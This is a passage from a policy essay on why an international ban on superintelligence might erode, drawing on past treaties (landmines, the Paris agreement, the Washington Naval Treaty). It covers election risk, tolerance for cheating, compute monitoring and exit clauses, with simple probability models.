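Countries left the landmine ban because the threat they faced had changed, while domestic demand drove the changes on coca and cannabis. The cost of arresting large numbers of cannabis users added to the case for legalization, and defection by American states made it easier for other countries to defect. New technology contributed least in these cases, though drones and 3D printers have made mines easier to produce and lay.

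A ban on superintelligence would probably erode first through technological change. Better training methods would reduce the compute needed for a dangerous system from the day the ban began, and companies might keep building data centers for permitted work.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how more chips would affect a pause between two countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader and gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes twelve months. The leader has that long to detect a secret project and respond. But if computing power doubles every six months during the pause, a follower that starts cheating after two years needs only 5.7 months to catch up.

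As the response time gets shorter, deterring cheating requires better and more expensive monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also do verified safety research during the pause, cooperation lasts 25.5 months.

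Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumptions about what each government values. The model also assumes no limit on the growth of computing power, whereas the MIRI draft would allow a limit on chip production. But the mechanism is plausible. Advances in technology would raise the cost of enforcement and give each government more reason to fear that the other could cheat. That fear could lead one of the two main parties to leave, much as a changed threat led countries to leave the landmine treaty.

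The ban's success might also weaken it. If it worked, nobody would see a superintelligent system do harm, and companies could argue that the danger had been exaggerated. That argument would be mistaken, because under a perfectly effective ban there would be no disaster whether or not the danger was real, so the absence of one is not evidence either way.

People may be persuaded to lift a ban even if it is working. Caulkins reports that American states have lifted almost all their stricter limits on fireworks in recent decades, even though bans seem to have reduced injuries. Nuclear weapons have kept their stigma through eight decades without use in war, but people know what happened to Hiroshima. A ban on superintelligence would have no comparable event behind it, though accidents with existing AI systems might serve as reminders of the danger. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI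 incidents in 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious actors. He warns that if governments treated incidents as grounds for keeping the limits, someone who wanted the ban to continue could cause them deliberately.

### A change of government

A single election could end the ban before advances in technology do. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 under a new president and left again in 2026 after the previous president returned to office. Its policy on landmines has also changed with the party in power.

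When the United States left the Paris agreement, the other members stayed, because each could still cut its own emissions and its rivals gained little from the exit. A ban on superintelligence would be less likely to survive a similar exit. If the United States left to build superintelligence, China would have little reason to stay. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of fleets, one member's withdrawal ended the treaty for all. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

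Suppose each American presidential election has a 20 percent chance of producing a president who abandons the ban. The chance that it survives seven elections, or about 28 years, is

0.8⁷ ≈ 21 percent.

If the chance at each election were only 5 percent, the figure would be 70 percent. These calculations leave out China, where a new leader could also reverse course. A ban meant to last for decades would need continued support from both American parties and the Chinese leadership.

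### How much leakage each ban can bear

None of the breaches of earlier treaties destroyed the regime, partly because a single breach did limited harm.

| Ban | What one breach does | How much leakage the ban can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Supplies some users, a few of whom may die | High: hundreds of millions of people use drugs, and the ban continues |
| Whaling | Kills part of one whale population | Moderate: most populations can recover from a small catch |
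| Landmines | Endangers people in one area | Moderate: fewer mines still mean fewer deaths |
| Nuclear weapons | Gives one more country a bomb, which others can deter | Low: four countries have built bombs outside the treaty |
| Superintelligence | Might permanently end human control | Possibly none |

The last row describes a breach that produces superintelligence, but most breaches of a compute threshold would not. If a university trained a protein model slightly above the limit, people outside the university might notice no effect. A threshold set far below the dangerous level therefore gives the ban some tolerance for cheating, but that margin shrinks as methods improve.

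Supporters can reply that even an imperfect ban would delay superintelligence. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone secretly builds it, the ban has an even chance of lasting about six and a half years. Researchers could use that time to make AI systems safer, and people would get to live those years.

The reply is strong if the researchers make progress, but a secret project may be more dangerous than the law-abiding ones that stopped. Suppose a secret project is twice as risky as an open one would be at the same date, and each year of safety research cuts the risk of both by 10 percent. The secret project's risk falls to that of building without a ban today after

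log 2 / log(1 / 0.9) ≈ 6.6 years.

On these numbers, the ban has only about an even chance of lasting long enough to make the eventual system safer, though people would still gain the years before it is built. If research cut the risk by 20 percent a year, about three years would be enough. Scher and colleagues think a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. So a leaky ban is worth much more if governments pay for safety research while it lasts.

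### Exit terms and review clauses

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to make leaving difficult. It has no end date, and a country may leave only if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, the same test as in the NPT. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines.

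This would work against a country that left reluctantly, but one that left to build superintelligence would want to keep its chips and might expel the inspectors first, as North Korea did. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest options that do not depend on its cooperation. Manufacturers could design new chips to stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their approval. Governments could also keep important data centers in third countries, which could seize the equipment if its owner left. The United States and China would probably resist both options, since they would give other countries power over their industries.

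Locks built into chips can also slow an honest country's response to cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares such locks with arrangements that either side can quickly abandon. Cheating on an arrangement that is easy to abandon is less attractive because the other side can resume work at once. With locks, a country that has secretly found a way around them gains a head start while the other side works out how to unlock its own chips. But locks may be safer if even a short breach could be catastrophic, because they make it harder for anyone to break the rules quickly and on a large scale. A short breach of a ban on superintelligence could be catastrophic, so locks seem worth the disadvantage in that case.

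Finke would make leaving easier. He proposes a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave early with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a frontier data center. The notice is short so that members can stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that suddenly starts to catch up. If no such country existed, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

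A fixed term might attract governments that would refuse a permanent ban. The serious drawback is that a government that wanted to end the ban could simply refuse to renew it under Finke's plan, whereas under the MIRI draft it would have to announce its exit, give a reason and face the consequences. Four months is also too long to protect the other members if the departing country keeps its chips, because a large data center can finish a forbidden training run in days.

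Regular reviews could catch some problems earlier. The MIRI draft requires a conference only every three years, whereas Miotti's reviews are yearly. In Gan's example, cooperation would fail about seventeen months before the first MIRI conference. The draft partly makes up for this by letting its technical body test new models and adjust the limits between conferences, subject to the council's veto. The United States and China could each leave the treaty, though neither could loosen it alone.

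A ban treaty could also forbid reservations, as the landmine treaty does, so that no country could rejoin with an exception for its own superintelligence project. In the United States, Congress could require its consent before a president withdraws the country from the ban. It passed such a law for NATO in 2023, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether Congress can stop a president from withdrawing from a treaty.
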